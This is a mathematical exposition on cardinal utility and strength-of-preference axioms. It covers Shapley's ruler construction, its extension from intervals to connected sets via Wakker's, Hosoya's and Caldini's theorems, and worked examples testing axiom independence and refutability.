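We assigned these values using only her answers about which changes tie, and at every mark the value equals √x/10.

Differences between the values rank the transitions between marks correctly. Any four marks belong to a common ruler, so we can compare the number of steps in each transition. If both transitions are gains, we move them so that both start at the lower of their two starting marks. By consistency, the one that then ends higher is the greater improvement. If both are losses, we move them to the higher of the two starting marks instead. A gain ranks above a loss, and transitions with equal numbers of steps tie.

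### From the marks to every income

We still have to show that the marks come arbitrarily near every member of D. We first check that the steps of the successive rulers shrink to nothing. Let hₙ be mark 1 of ruler n. The numbers hₙ decrease and never fall below a₀, so they converge to some h in D. Since hₙ is the midpoint of a₀ and hₙ₋₁, we have [hₙ₋₁,hₙ] = [hₙ,a₀]. In the limit, continuity gives [h,h] = [h,a₀]. Going from a₀ to h is therefore worth the same as staying at h, so h = a₀. In the example, the values of hₙ are 100, 25, 6.25, 1.5625 and so on, which converge to 0.

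For any x above a₀, let yₙ be the highest mark of ruler n that is not greater than x. This mark exists because the marks cannot accumulate below x. The change from yₙ to x is less than one step of ruler n, so [hₙ,a₀] > [x,yₙ]. Each ruler contains all the marks of the one before, so the numbers yₙ never decrease, and they converge to some y ≤ x. In the limit, [a₀,a₀] ≥ [x,y], so going from y to x is not a gain. Hence y = x, and the marks yₙ converge to x. For x below a₀, the same argument works with the lowest marks that are not less than x.

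We can now define u everywhere. If x lies between two neighbouring marks of ruler n, with values p/2ⁿ and (p + 1)/2ⁿ, then u(x) must lie between those values. Each further ruler halves the range, so only one value is possible. If x is the highest or lowest member of D and is not a mark, u(x) is the limit of the values of the marks that approach it.

For an income of 50, the successive rulers give these bounds:

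| Ruler | Nearest marks | Bounds on u(50) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 and 100 | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 25 and 56.25 | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 3 | 39.06 and 56.25 | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 4 | 47.27 and 56.25 | 0.6875 and 0.75 |

The bounds converge to √50/10, about 0.7071. After ten halvings we know the utility of every income to within a thousandth, provided the woman's answers placed the marks exactly. We can already settle one of the comparisons she began with from the first ruler. Since u(50) is above 0.5, going from 0 to 50 is a greater improvement than going from 50 to 100.

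The function u is strictly increasing because at least two marks lie between any two members of D. It is continuous because its values near any x stay between its values at the marks on either side of x, and those two values differ by at most 2/2ⁿ.

Finally, we check that differences in u rank all transitions, not only those between marks. Suppose first that u(x) − u(y) > u(z) − u(w). Choose sequences of marks that converge to x, y, z and w. Since u is continuous, the corresponding inequality eventually holds for the marks, so the transitions between them rank in the same order. Continuity of the ordering then gives [x,y] ≥ [z,w]. This last step uses the full continuity axiom, in which all four alternatives vary at once.

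A limit can turn a strict ranking into a tie, so we need one more argument to show that [x,y] > [z,w]. We lower x slightly to x′, or raise y slightly to y′, keeping the inequality between the utility differences strict. At least one of these is possible unless x is the lowest member of D and y the highest, in which case u(x) − u(y) could not exceed another difference. If we lower x, consistency gives [x,y] > [x′,y], and the previous paragraph gives [x′,y] ≥ [z,w]. If we raise y, consistency in the second place gives [x,y] > [x,y′], and the previous paragraph gives [x,y′] ≥ [z,w].

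Now suppose that u(x) − u(y) = u(z) − u(w). Raising x or w slightly, or lowering y or z slightly, makes the left-hand side larger than the right. At least one of these changes must be possible. Otherwise x and w would be the highest member of D and y and z the lowest, so the left-hand side would be positive and the right-hand side negative. After the change, the first transition ranks above the second. Letting the change shrink to zero, we get [x,y] ≥ [z,w] by continuity. The same argument with the two transitions exchanged gives [z,w] ≥ [x,y], so they tie. This completes the proof that [x,y] ≥ [z,w] exactly when u(x) − u(y) ≥ u(z) − u(w).

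### Why the scale is unique

Uniqueness follows from the same midpoint argument that supports Lange's claim, which applies because u is continuous on D and so its values fill an interval. Any other difference representation v equals au + b with a > 0, where b = v(a₀) and a = v(a₁) − v(a₀) because u is 0 at a₀ and 1 at a₁. As in Alt's theorem, we need not assume that v is continuous.

The choice of a₀ and a₁ therefore affects only the zero and the unit. If we had started with 0 and 16 in the example, ruler 0 would have had the marks 0, 16 and 64, and ruler 1 the marks 0, 4, 16, 36, 64 and 100. The value at each mark x on ruler 1 would have been √x/4, giving 0, ½, 1, 1½, 2 and 2½. This is 2.5 times √x/10, and on both scales going from 0 to 25 is half the improvement of going from 0 to 100.

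## Which sets of alternatives the theorem covers

Shapley's proof uses the fact that incomes lie on a line when it finds incomes between other incomes and when it takes limits of increasing sequences. Baskets of goods do not lie on a line, and a short list of jobs has nothing between its members. But the three axioms do not mention a line, so we can state them for any set with a notion of nearness and ask for which sets they still guarantee a utility function.

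### Four jobs

Suppose a person ranks four jobs, p₀, p₁, p₂ and p₃, from worst to best, and compares changes of job by these scores:

| | From p₀ | From p₁ | From p₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| To p₁ | 30 | | |
| To p₂ | 40 | 20 | |
| To p₃ | 60 | 50 | 10 |

Staying put scores 0, and each loss scores the negative of the matching gain. Only the order of the scores matters, so she ranks the improvements

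[p₃,p₀] > [p₃,p₁] > [p₂,p₀] > [p₁,p₀] > [p₂,p₁] > [p₃,p₂].

All three of Shapley's axioms hold. Consistency requires that, from any given starting job, a better new job makes a better change, and the scores in each column rise from top to bottom. Losses follow the same pattern. Crossover concerns ties, and the only ties here are between a transition and itself and between staying put at different jobs. For these, crossover requires that [x,y] = [x,y] imply [x,x] = [y,y] and the reverse, which holds because both equalities are true. Continuity holds trivially, as it did for whole loaves and bottles.

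Yet no utility function represents this ranking by differences. Since [p₁,p₀] > [p₃,p₂], the first step would have to be larger than the third. But [p₃,p₁] > [p₂,p₀] requires the second and third steps together to be larger than the first and second together, so the third step would have to be larger than the first.

Her ranking is Gerasimou's four-alternative example turned upside down, and it violates Concatenation in the same way.

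On a line, Concatenation follows from the exchange rule, but the proof of that rule needs alternatives that are missing here. The exchange rule would let us infer [p₃,p₂] ≥ [p₁,p₀] from [p₃,p₁] ≥ [p₂,p₀]. The proof uses a job x₀ between p₂ and p₃ with [x₀,p₁] = [p₂,p₀], then applies crossover to the tie. There is no such job, so we cannot apply crossover.

Reversal can also fail with only three jobs. Suppose the lower step, between p₀ and p₁, is both the greater gain and the lesser loss, so that [p₁,p₀] > [p₂,p₁] but [p₀,p₁] > [p₁,p₂]. If the two-step changes are the greatest gain and the greatest loss, the three axioms still hold, but again no utility function exists.

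Having infinitely many alternatives does not guarantee a utility function if they fall into separate pieces. Suppose a person's income can lie between 0 and 1, 10 and 11, 20 and 21, or 30 and 31. A change from one range to another gets its score from the table, with ranges in place of jobs, plus the difference between the two positions within their ranges. Going from 0.2 to 10.7 therefore scores 30 + 0.5. A change within a range scores only the difference. The scores vary continuously, and the other two axioms hold too, but the incomes 0, 10, 20 and 30 have the same scores as the four jobs, so no utility function fits them. This person could not extend her ranking to all incomes from 0 to 31 without breaking an axiom, because Shapley's theorem would then give a utility function for the whole range, including those four incomes.

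### Connected sets: Wakker's theorem

A connected set has no such gaps. Wakker proved that an intensity ordering on any connected space has a continuous difference representation exactly when it is continuous and satisfies Reversal and Concatenation. On such a space, continuity implies solvability and the Archimedean property, so the theorem of Krantz and his colleagues gives a utility function u. The remaining step is to show that u is continuous.

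Suppose u is not continuous. The derived preference is continuous, so a jump in u must leave a gap in its values. Say some alternatives have utility 5 and others 6, but none has a utility in between. Then no two alternatives can differ in utility by an amount between 0 and 1. If two differed by 0.4, for example, solvability would supply an alternative with utility 5.6, inside the gap. Utility levels therefore lie at least one unit apart. The alternatives above any given level would then form a piece separate from the rest, which is impossible in a connected set.

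In this theorem Reversal and Concatenation do the work that consistency and crossover do in Shapley's. Wakker conjectured that Shapley's axioms would also be enough on any connected space. Two later writers set out to extend Shapley's theorem beyond the line, each with an additional condition on the set:

| | Set of alternatives | Axioms for a weak order on transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | An interval | Consistency, crossover, continuity |
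| Wakker | Connected | Reversal, Concatenation, continuity |
| Hosoya | Separable and path-connected | Consistency, crossover, continuity |
| Caldini | Separable and connected | Consistency, crossover, continuity |

### Path-connected sets: Hosoya's theorem

A set is path-connected if a continuous path within the set joins any two of its points. Every convex set is path-connected, since a straight line will do, so the condition covers baskets of divisible goods. Hosoya proved that on a separable, path-connected space the three axioms are necessary and sufficient for a continuous difference representation. (He also assumed that any two points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap, as ordinary spaces do.)

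He followed Shapley's plan of rulers and marks. Connectedness is enough for the midpoints and the intermediate transitions. The difficulty comes at the end, when we extend the ranking from the marks to everything else by taking limits. On a line, the marks come arbitrarily near every income. In a general set, they come arbitrarily near every alternative in utility, but not necessarily in the set itself, and the continuity axiom applies only to alternatives that converge in the set.

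Hosoya closed the gap with a lemma. For any alternative x that is not the best, there is an x′ that ties with x and a sequence of better alternatives, each tied with some mark, that converges to x′. On a path from x to something better, let x′ be the last point that is no better than x. Utility rises continuously from the level of x just after x′, so the path must pass through the values p/2ⁿ just above that level, at points that converge to x′.

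Hosoya reported that he could not prove this lemma without a path. To show that a connected set can contain points that no path joins, he gave the set of all points (1/t, sin t) in the plane, for t other than 0, together with the vertical segment from (0,−1) to (0,1). As t grows, the curve approaches the segment while swinging between heights −1 and 1. It comes arbitrarily near every point of the segment, so the set is connected. No path leads from the segment to the curve, because such a path would have to make infinitely many full swings in an arbitrarily short time, which continuity rules out.

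Suppose someone choosing among these points prefers those further to the right, so that all the points on the segment tie. The proof of the lemma requires a path from (0, ½) to a better point, and there is none. The lemma is still true here, because the curve to the right of the segment crosses height ½ infinitely often, ever closer to (0, ½), and has marks as near as we like to each crossing. The proof therefore doesn't cover this example, though the example is not a counterexample to the theorem.

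The lemma is false for some connected sets. Some discontinuous functions f satisfy f(s + t) = f(s) + f(t) for all numbers s and t and have connected graphs. Let the alternatives be the points (s, f(s)) of such a graph, and let a person rank changes by the difference in s, so that s is a continuous difference representation of her ranking. If the rulers start at s = 0 and s = 1, all the marks lie on one straight line in the plane, because f(q) = q·f(1) for every fraction q. Since f is discontinuous, the graph also has points off that line. No sequence of marks converges to such a point, and no other alternative ties with it, so the lemma fails. A proof for all connected sets must therefore avoid the lemma.

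### Caldini's theorem and its routine step

Caldini, in a paper written in 2020 and posted in 2022, stated the theorem for connected, separable sets without requiring them to be path-connected. He learned of the open problem from the economist Massimo Marinacci. He started from two weak orders, one on alternatives and one on transitions, but consistency makes the order on alternatives the one derived from the order on transitions, so his axioms are the same as Shapley's.

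He first treated preferences without ties. The alternatives then form a chain with no jumps and no missing limits, and the order of the chain defines nearness. He showed that such a chain has a distance that agrees with its order, so sequences are enough to describe limits and Shapley's construction works almost unchanged. For preferences with ties, he grouped the alternatives into indifference classes and applied the first result to the chain of classes. He called it "routine" to show that the ranking of classes inherits the properties of the original ranking.

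This is routine for completeness, transitivity, consistency and crossover. Continuity is different because it requires a ranking to hold in the limit when alternatives converge, and classes can converge in the chain even when no alternatives chosen from them converge in the set. The graph of f is an example, even though it has no ties. As fractions q approach a number s whose point lies off the line, the points (q, f(q)) approach (s, f(s)) in preference but stay away from it in the plane. Caldini's proof is therefore incomplete when the set has its own notion of nearness, as baskets do, though the theorem may still be correct.

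### Reducing the problem to an interval

We can supply the missing step by transferring the problem to an interval. Qin and Shubik describe Shapley's domain as the range of an ordinal utility function, but Shapley assumed continuity on that range. If we instead assume continuity on the original alternatives, we have to prove it for the range.

Let X be connected and separable, with an intensity ordering that satisfies the three axioms. The derived preference is a continuous weak order, so by the Eilenberg–Debreu theorem it has a continuous ordinal utility function v. Because X is connected, the values of v fill an interval I. If I is a single point, all alternatives are indifferent and any constant function represents the intensity ordering.

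Next, we rank transitions between numbers in I. For numbers s, t, p and q, we choose alternatives x, y, z and w with these utilities, and let [s,t] ≥ [p,q] when [x,y] ≥ [z,w]. Which alternatives we choose does not matter, because tied alternatives are interchangeable. If x ties with x′, consistency gives [x,z] = [x′,z] for any z. Crossover then gives [x,x′] = [z,z], and applying it again with the two sides swapped gives [z,x] = [z,x′]. The new ranking is a weak order and inherits consistency and crossover.

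Fix t, p and q, and let S be the set of all s in I with [s,t] ≥ [p,q]. By consistency, if S contains a number, it contains every larger number in I. So S is empty, all of I, or all numbers in I from some s₀ upwards, with or without s₀ itself. We have to rule out the case without s₀, because it is the only one where S is not closed.

In that case, the set of alternatives x with v(x) > s₀ is open, because v is continuous. It is also closed by the continuity axiom, because it consists of exactly the alternatives with [x,y] ≥ [z,w]. But the only parts of a connected set that are both open and closed are the empty set and the whole set, and this set is neither, since it is not empty and omits the alternatives with utility s₀. So the case cannot arise, and S is closed.

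The same argument works for t, p and q. For the starting points t and q, it uses the second form of consistency, in which a better starting point means a smaller improvement. The proof of that form given above for the line needs only connectedness.

Continuity in each number separately does not in general imply continuity in all of them together. The function st/(s² + t²), with the value 0 at s = t = 0, is continuous in s for each t and in t for each s. But it equals ½ wherever s = t ≠ 0, even arbitrarily close to the origin, so it is not continuous there. For a fixed positive t, it rises until s = t and then falls. Our ranking cannot behave like this, because [s,t] only improves as s rises and only worsens as t rises.

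To use this, suppose that [p,q] > [s,t]. We want the strict ranking to survive any small enough change in the four numbers.

- Raise s slightly to s⁺, so that [p,q] > [s⁺,t] still holds. Continuity in s alone allows this.
- Keeping s⁺, lower t slightly to t⁻, so that [p,q] > [s⁺,t⁻].
- Keeping both, lower p to p⁻, and then raise q to q⁺, so that [p⁻,q⁺] > [s⁺,t⁻].

If one of the numbers is already at the end of I, leave it where it is. We have now moved all four numbers in the unfavourable direction, and the ranking still holds. Any nearby numbers s′ ≤ s⁺, t′ ≥ t⁻, p′ ≥ p⁻ and q′ ≤ q⁺ satisfy

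[p′,q′] ≥ [p⁻,q⁺] > [s⁺,t⁻] ≥ [s′,t′].

Small enough changes therefore leave a strict ranking unchanged, so limits preserve weak rankings, which is the full continuity axiom on I. Shapley's theorem then gives a continuous function U on I whose differences represent the new ranking, and u(x) = U(v(x)) is a continuous difference representation on X. This representation is unique up to a positive affine transformation because its values fill an interval.

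The argument uses nearness in X only through v and through sets of alternatives that are both open and closed. It doesn't need marks that converge to x in X, so it applies to the sine curve and the graph of f as well as to baskets.

### The same doubt about another theorem

*On separate continuity and separate convexity* recounts that Young, and Kruse and Deely, proved that separate and joint continuity coincide on open sets for functions of several variables that are monotone in each variable.

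A similar question arose in economics. In 1968 W. M. Gorman published results on when a utility function splits into separate parts for separate groups of goods, assuming path-connected sets. Over the next six years Gorman, Karl Vind and Murat Sertel argued in print over whether connected sets were enough. Wakker recounts that Murphy settled the question with an elementary proof that they are, as long as they are also separable. Murphy's two-page *A Note on Weak Separability* (1981) relies on the joint continuity of monotone functions.

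The published results on Shapley's axioms are less clear. Fuhrken and Richter (1991), in *Additive Utility*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a continuous cardinal utility on connected spaces. Köbberling (2006), in *Strength of preference and cardinal utility*, gave more general conditions for difference representations and reported that all earlier derivations of cardinal utility follow directly from them. Those derivations include Shapley's theorem on a line, but the conjecture is about whether his axioms are enough on other sets. Hosoya cited neither article when he described the question as unresolved, and his 2023 article still states the existence theorem only for path-connected sets.

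### Whether separability is needed

The reduction uses separability only to obtain the ordinal utility function v, which we can do without. The earlier derivation of the exchange rule for incomes relied only on consistency, crossover and the existence of intermediate transitions. All of these are available on any connected set, so the same derivation works there with "better" in place of "larger". Concatenation and Reversal follow from exchange as before. A ranking that satisfies Shapley's axioms on a connected set therefore satisfies Wakker's axioms. Since Wakker's theorem does not assume separability, the ranking has a continuous difference representation, which confirms the conjecture.

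It also corrects Hosoya's comparison of his axioms with Wakker's. On a connected set the two lists are equivalent, since each holds exactly when a continuous difference representation exists. Hosoya considered his axioms weaker, and the two theorems independent, because his own theorem needed paths. He had written Reversal in a stronger form, in which [x,y] ≥ [z,w] implies [w,y] ≥ [z,x], which is a version of exchange.

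Hosoya needed separability only to prove the Archimedean property, which he did with an ordinal utility function. Connectedness is enough there too. Suppose equal steps a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on lead upwards forever without passing some alternative b. An alternative is reachable if some aₖ is better than it.

- The reachable alternatives form an open set, because for each k the alternatives worse than aₖ do. The set contains a₀ but not b.
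- Let x be unreachable, and let x⁻ be the alternative one step below it, which solvability supplies. Then x⁻ is unreachable too, since if aₖ were better than x⁻, aₖ₊₁ would be better than x.
- Everything better than x⁻ is therefore unreachable, and these alternatives form an open set that contains x. So the unreachable alternatives also form an open set.

The two open sets would split X into two pieces, which is impossible if X is connected.

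Economists do use connected sets that are not separable. One example is the set of endless streams of yearly income that never exceed some bound, where two streams are near when their incomes are close in every year. The streams in which each year's income is either 0 or 1 are all at distance 1 from one another, and there are uncountably many of them, so no countable set comes near every stream. Someone who ranks changes by the discounted sum of income, which gives each year a little less weight than the one before, satisfies all three axioms on this set. Wakker's theorem covers this case, but Hosoya's does not.

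This may look surprising, because a continuous preference on a set that is not separable can fail to have any utility function. One example is a preference on the long line, which consists of copies of the interval from 0 to 1, each without its right-hand end, laid one after another. There are too many copies to list, though only countably many come before any given point. The long line is connected, and someone who always prefers to be further along it has a continuous preference. But a utility function would need a separate fraction for each copy, as it did for each amount of bread when bread always came before wine, and there are more copies than fractions.

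No ranking of changes with this derived preference can satisfy Shapley's axioms. The axioms would require equal steps along the long line to pass every point, but any infinite sequence of steps stays below some point, because countably many steps cannot get through uncountably many copies. The three axioms thus exclude such cases without the separability assumption needed when only alternatives are ranked.

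## Counting axioms and testing their independence

For someone choosing among baskets of divisible goods, Alt's seven axioms and Shapley's three are logically equivalent and lead to the same utility function. Each list holds exactly when the person's ranking of changes has a continuous difference representation. Shapley's shorter list therefore assumes as much as Alt's, although a single axiom on it may require less than its counterpart. Crossover, for example, concerns only ties, while Alt's axiom V covers every comparison.

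### What the numbers leave out

The number of axioms depends partly on how they are grouped, because two axioms joined by "and" make one. Alt's axiom III has six clauses, each stated once for baskets and once for transitions, and he could have numbered them separately. Conversely, the single axiom "the ranking has a continuous difference representation" is both necessary and sufficient, but it is useless because it assumes what the theorem is supposed to prove.

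Shapley's three axioms do not include completeness and transitivity, which he built into the idea of a ranking, or the requirement that the alternatives form an interval. According to Caldini, Shapley replaced the usual long list of postulates with strong topological conditions. Much of what Suppes and Winet had stated as axioms thus became a property of the set of alternatives.

Unnumbered assumptions are easy to lose track of. In his 2021 article, Hosoya defines the ranking of transitions only as a binary relation, although his proofs use its completeness and transitivity. His 2023 article adds both to the definition.

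The table below counts each system's axioms by the same rule. Completeness and transitivity count as one axiom each for every ranking, any restriction on the set of alternatives counts as one, and the other axioms count as they are numbered in the original papers.

| System | Rankings | Set of alternatives | Published count | Recount | Necessary as well as sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alt | Baskets, transitions | Baskets of divisible goods | 7 | 9 | Yes |
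| Suppes and Winet | Alternatives, gaps | Any | 11 | 11 | No |
| Scott and Suppes | Transitions | Any | 8 | 8 | No |
| Krantz and colleagues | Transitions | Any | 5 | 6 | No |
| Shapley | Transitions | Interval, larger is better | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| Wakker | Transitions | Connected | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| Hosoya | Transitions | Separable and path-connected | 3 | 6 | Yes |

With this recount, the difference between five axioms and three disappears. Another rule would give other totals, for instance by counting separability and path-connectedness as two assumptions, so neither the recount nor the published numbers measure the strength of the axioms. We can instead compare which rankings satisfy each list. On an interval of incomes, the lists marked "yes" admit exactly the same rankings. On sets that are not connected, they can admit different ones, as in the example of the four jobs, which satisfies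 Shapley's three axioms but violates Concatenation.

Independence, too, is partly a matter of wording. Suppose a list has axioms A, B and C, none of which follows from those before it. We can replace B with "if A, then B" and C with "if A and B, then C". The new list is equivalent to the old one, and its axioms are independent. A ranking that violates A satisfies the other two trivially, one that satisfies A but violates B violates only the second, and one that satisfies A and B but violates C violates only the third. Since anyone can make a list independent this way, independence is informative only when each axiom makes a claim that we can understand, and might want to reject, separately.

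### One failure at a time

To prove that an axiom is independent of the others, we need an example that satisfies them and violates it. *A Set of Independent Axioms* (Suppes, 1951) does this for quantities that add, such as mass. For each of its seven axioms, it gives a small example that violates only that axiom. In one example, the only quantity is the number 1, with ordinary addition, so 1 + 1 is outside the set.

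The same method works for Shapley's system. Suppose the alternatives are bank balances, which can be any real number, including negative ones, and a person always prefers a higher balance. We also test completeness and transitivity, which makes five conditions. Each row of this table gives a rule that ranks transitions and violates only one of the five.

| Condition that fails | [x,y] ≥ [z,w] holds when | Example of the failure |
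|---|---|---|
| Completeness | x − y ≥ z − w and x³ − y³ ≥ z³ − w³ | Neither of [2,0] and [4,3] ranks at least as high as the other |
| Transitivity | The pair x, w scores at least as much as the pair y, z, where a pair scores twice its larger number plus its smaller | [3,2] = [2,0] and [2,0] = [5,4], but [5,4] > [3,2] |
| Crossover | x ≥ z | [1,0] = [1,5], but [1,1] > [0,5] |
| Continuity | The change from y to x ranks at least as high as that from w to z, first by whether it brings the balance above zero, then by amount | [1/n,0] > [0,−5] for every n, but [0,−5] > [0,0] |
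| Consistency | y − x ≥ w − z | 1 is better than 0, but [0,0] > [1,0] |

In the first row, the person ranks one change above another only if two advisers agree, one measuring utility by x and the other by x³. Any tie is a tie for both advisers, so crossover holds. This ranking also satisfies all three of Hosoya's axioms but has no difference representation, which shows why his definition needed its later addition.

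Whether completeness is independent depends on how we state continuity. The continuity axiom requires weak rankings to hold in the limit. If we also required strict rankings to hold under small changes, completeness would be redundant by Schmeidler's theorem about connected spaces. The two requirements are equivalent for a complete ranking, so the difference matters only when completeness is not assumed.

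The transitivity row has a natural interpretation in the experiment with household appliances. Suppes and Winet imagined giving a housewife a toaster and a waxer, then asking whether she would rather exchange the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Their colleague Donald Davidson pointed out that her answer is also a preference between two pairs: the waffle iron and the waxer, or the toaster and the blender. In general, [x,y] ranks at least as high as [z,w] when she likes the pair x and w at least as much as the pair y and z.

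If we collect the answers in this way, crossover cannot fail. Exchanging y and z turns a comparison of [x,y] with [z,w] into a comparison of [x,z] with [y,w], but both are choices between the same two pairs. Someone who counts the better member of each pair twice therefore satisfies crossover and violates transitivity instead. Which axiom a flaw in someone's judgements violates can thus depend on what we ask.

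The man in the crossover row judges a change only by where it leaves him. He ranks a rise from 0 to 1 equal to a fall from 5 to 1, because both end at 1. Crossover would then require staying at 1 to tie with falling from 5 to 0, but he ranks staying at 1 higher. He still satisfies Concatenation, because extending a change backwards doesn't alter its end point, so the change that ends higher stays ahead. He violates Reversal because undoing the changes turns their starting points, which he ignored, into end points.

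For the continuity row, we give each balance x the pair (0,x) if x ≤ 0 and (1,x) if x > 0. We subtract pairs component by component and rank the differences by their first components, using the second only to break ties. Subtraction of pairs obeys the same rules as subtraction of numbers, so crossover and consistency hold. But going from 0 to 1 is a greater improvement than going from 1 to any larger balance, so the equal steps from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and so on never add up to the step from 0 to 1. The Archimedean property therefore fails, and no real-valued utility has differences that represent this person's ranking of changes.

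Failures of continuity can also be mild. The wine drinker who gets a bonus for completing a dozen violates only continuity. Her utility is still a difference representation, but it has a jump.

Hosoya objects that the axioms of Krantz and his colleagues are not independent. This is correct if we add their axioms to a continuous ranking on a connected set, because solvability and the Archimedean axiom then hold automatically. But Krantz and his colleagues assumed no topology. Without one, the person who puts bread before wine and can owe wine violates only the Archimedean axiom, and three jobs with utilities 0, 1 and 3 violate only solvability. Someone who ranks changes in income by (x − y)(x² + y²) violates only Concatenation. At least three of the five axioms are therefore independent of the others.

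### Consistency depends on what we start from

The last row of the table describes someone who prefers a higher balance but ranks transitions as if lower balances were better. She would rather have 1 than 0, yet she ranks going from 0 to 1 below staying at 0. Her ranking of transitions is consistent by itself, since it has the continuous difference representation u(x) = −x, but it contradicts her separately stated preference for higher balances.

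If we derive the preference from the ranking of transitions, as Hosoya does, she prefers lower balances and satisfies consistency. On a connected set, consistency then follows from the other axioms, so no ranking of transitions can violate only consistency.

Let X be any connected space, and let the person's ranking of transitions be a weak order that satisfies crossover and continuity. Define x ≿ y to mean [x,y] ≥ [y,y]. We have to prove that, for every starting point z, x ≿ y exactly when [x,z] ≥ [y,z]. Fix x and y.

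1. As in Shapley's proof, crossover makes all transitions that change nothing tie.
2. A tie from one starting point is a tie from every starting point. Suppose [x,z] = [y,z]. Crossover gives [x,y] = [z,z]. For any other starting point t, we have [z,z] = [t,t], so [x,y] = [t,t]. Crossover, used in the other direction, gives [x,t] = [y,t].
3. Let A be the set of starting points z with [x,z] ≥ [y,z], and let B be the set of those with [y,z] ≥ [x,z]. By completeness, every point of X belongs to A or B. By continuity, both sets are closed.
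4. If A and B have a common member, [x,z] and [y,z] tie there, so by step 2 they tie everywhere, and both A and B are the whole of X. If they have no common member, they divide X into two closed sets that do not meet. Since X is connected, one of them must be empty.

Either way, A is empty or all of X. By definition, x ≿ y means that y belongs to A. So if x ≿ y, then A is all of X, and [x,z] ≥ [y,z] for every z. Conversely, if [x,z] ≥ [y,z] for some z, then A is not empty, so it is all of X and contains y, which means that x ≿ y. This proves consistency.

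Hosoya warned that a gap in the axiom may confuse readers. If [x,z] ≥ [y,z] for even one starting point z, then x ≿ y, whereas x ≿ y implies the comparison for every z. The proof closes this gap using crossover and continuity.

The wine drinker who violated Alt's axiom IV, because a gift of five bottles would embarrass her, illustrates the argument. She judges moving to five bottles a greater improvement than moving to four if she already has four, but a smaller one if she has none. If her judgements change continuously with her starting quantity, the two moves must be equally good from some quantity in between. Crossover then implies that going from four bottles to five is worth no more than staying at four, which contradicts her preference for five. She must therefore violate crossover or continuity as well as consistency.

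The result needs connectedness. Suppose a woman has only two possible jobs, a and b, and likes any change of job better than staying, with [a,b] > [b,a] > [a,a] = [b,b]. Crossover holds because the only ties are the ones it requires, and continuity holds trivially. The derived preference puts a at least as high as b, since [a,b] ≥ [b,b], but [b,a] > [a,a], so consistency fails. If her possible jobs instead formed a continuous numerical scale and she scored each change by the distance it covered, she would violate crossover too. Going from 0 to 1 would tie with going from 4 to 3, so crossover would require going from 3 to 1 to tie with going from 4 to 0, but those distances are 2 and 4.

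The nearest earlier statement of this redundancy seems to be Hosoya's remark, about Wakker's axioms, that consistency follows easily from continuity and the strong form of Reversal, a version of exchange. Exchange gives consistency even without continuity, because it makes [x,z] ≥ [y,z] equivalent to [x,y] ≥ [z,z], and all transitions that change nothing tie. Crossover applies only to ties, so the proof above has to use continuity and connectedness to produce one.

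Therefore, on a connected set, any weak order on transitions that satisfies crossover and continuity has a continuous difference representation. Hosoya criticised Alt for including axioms that follow from others, but one of Hosoya's own three axioms is also redundant.

If the preference is a separate ranking, as it is for Shapley and Caldini, we still need to assume part of consistency, namely that x ≿ y exactly when [x,y] ≥ [y,y]. When this holds, Hosoya says that the preference "matches" the ranking of transitions. Without this condition, the other axioms give a continuous utility function on the line, but it need not increase. It could be −x, or rise and then fall, as utility might for room temperature. The rankings that violate only consistency are exactly those whose utility function fails to increase somewhere.

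Counting thus includes a system's primitives, the notions it leaves undefined. Suppes proved that both the axioms and the primitives of his 1951 system were independent. A primitive is independent when the others do not determine it. In the system he built with Winet, preference is independent of the ranking of gaps. By contrast, a ranking of transitions determines a preference, so a system that starts from transitions can drop the separate preference ranking and the axioms that tie it to the rest.

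### Which axioms can answers refute?

An independent axiom need not be testable by itself. Suppose a person has compared finitely many changes in income, and her answers fit a weak order. Each change is a point in the plane, with the starting income on one axis and the final income on the other. We can assign numbers to the points she has ranked, in the order of her ranking, and extend them to a continuous function on the whole plane. Ranking all changes by this function gives a continuous ranking that agrees with her answers. So no finite number of answers can refute continuity by itself.

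Fagot, Adams and Robinson (1970) studied this kind of problem for measurement theory in general in *On the empirical status of axioms in theories of fundamental measurement*. Adams later extended their work to subjective probability in *On the Empirical Status of Measurement Axioms*. An axiom that no data can refute may look like a mathematical convenience that we could add or drop without changing what the theory claims about people.

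Continuity also changes what the other axioms imply. Suppose someone gives the two answers that the score (x − y)(x² + y²) produced earlier, ranking [7,6] above [4,0] and [6,0] above [7,4]. These answers contain no ties, so they do not violate crossover, and they agree with consistency and with a weak order. But no utility differences match both answers.

We can give up either crossover or continuity to accommodate him:

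- **Without crossover.** He ranks changes by this score. The ranking is continuous and consistent.
- **Without continuity.** He uses the same score, but when two different changes in income have equal scores, he ranks the one that ends higher above the other. Changes that leave his income the same all tie.

The second ranking satisfies crossover. Its only remaining ties are between a transition and itself and among the transitions that change nothing, and crossover turns each kind of tie into the other.

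The same trick works for any continuous score that rises with the end point, falls with the starting point and is zero only when nothing changes. Without continuity, crossover doesn't restrict such a person's strict comparisons, because we can always break the ties that would violate it. Continuity requires ties to exist, and crossover then restricts the strict comparisons around them. The man's two answers are therefore consistent with either axiom alone but not with both. Wakker's example has the same structure but uses 27 combinations, while two answers are enough here.

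A finite set of a person's answers refutes the whole theory exactly when the answers, together with her preference for more income, violate one of Scott's cancellation conditions. If some assignment of utilities to the incomes she mentions fits all her answers and gives higher incomes higher utilities, joining the assigned values with straight lines produces a continuous, increasing utility function for every income, and so a ranking that satisfies Shapley's axioms. If no such assignment exists, Farkas's lemma supplies a collection of her comparisons that balance but include a strict one, which violates a cancellation condition.

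Applied to incomes, the axioms of Alt, Wakker, Hosoya and Krantz's group all exclude the same finite sets of answers. The ranking we have just constructed satisfies all of them, and each list of axioms implies a difference representation, which is impossible if the answers violate a cancellation condition. The lists have three, five or seven axioms, but finite data can test the same infinite list of cancellation conditions in each.

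### Data that refute for good

Simon (1979) distinguishes two properties we might want in a testable theory. A theory is finitely testable if every set of observations that falsifies it has a finite subset that also falsifies it. It is irrevocably testable if, once a finite set of observations has falsified it, no further observations can reverse the falsification.

The theory that a person has a continuous difference representation fails the first requirement. The person who cares above all about having a positive balance has no such representation, but any finite list of her answers fits a continuous utility function that rises very steeply between zero and the smallest positive balance on the list. Only infinitely many answers, such as those about going from 0 to 1/n for every n, would show that no continuous utility function represents her preferences.

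Solvability causes a problem for the second requirement if we test it only on the alternatives at hand. The three jobs with utilities 0, 1 and 3 violate solvability, but adding a job with utility 2 removes the violation. If a person's answers about ten alternatives violate a cancellation condition, however, adding an eleventh cannot remove the violation, because any utility function for the eleven would also have to fit the ten.

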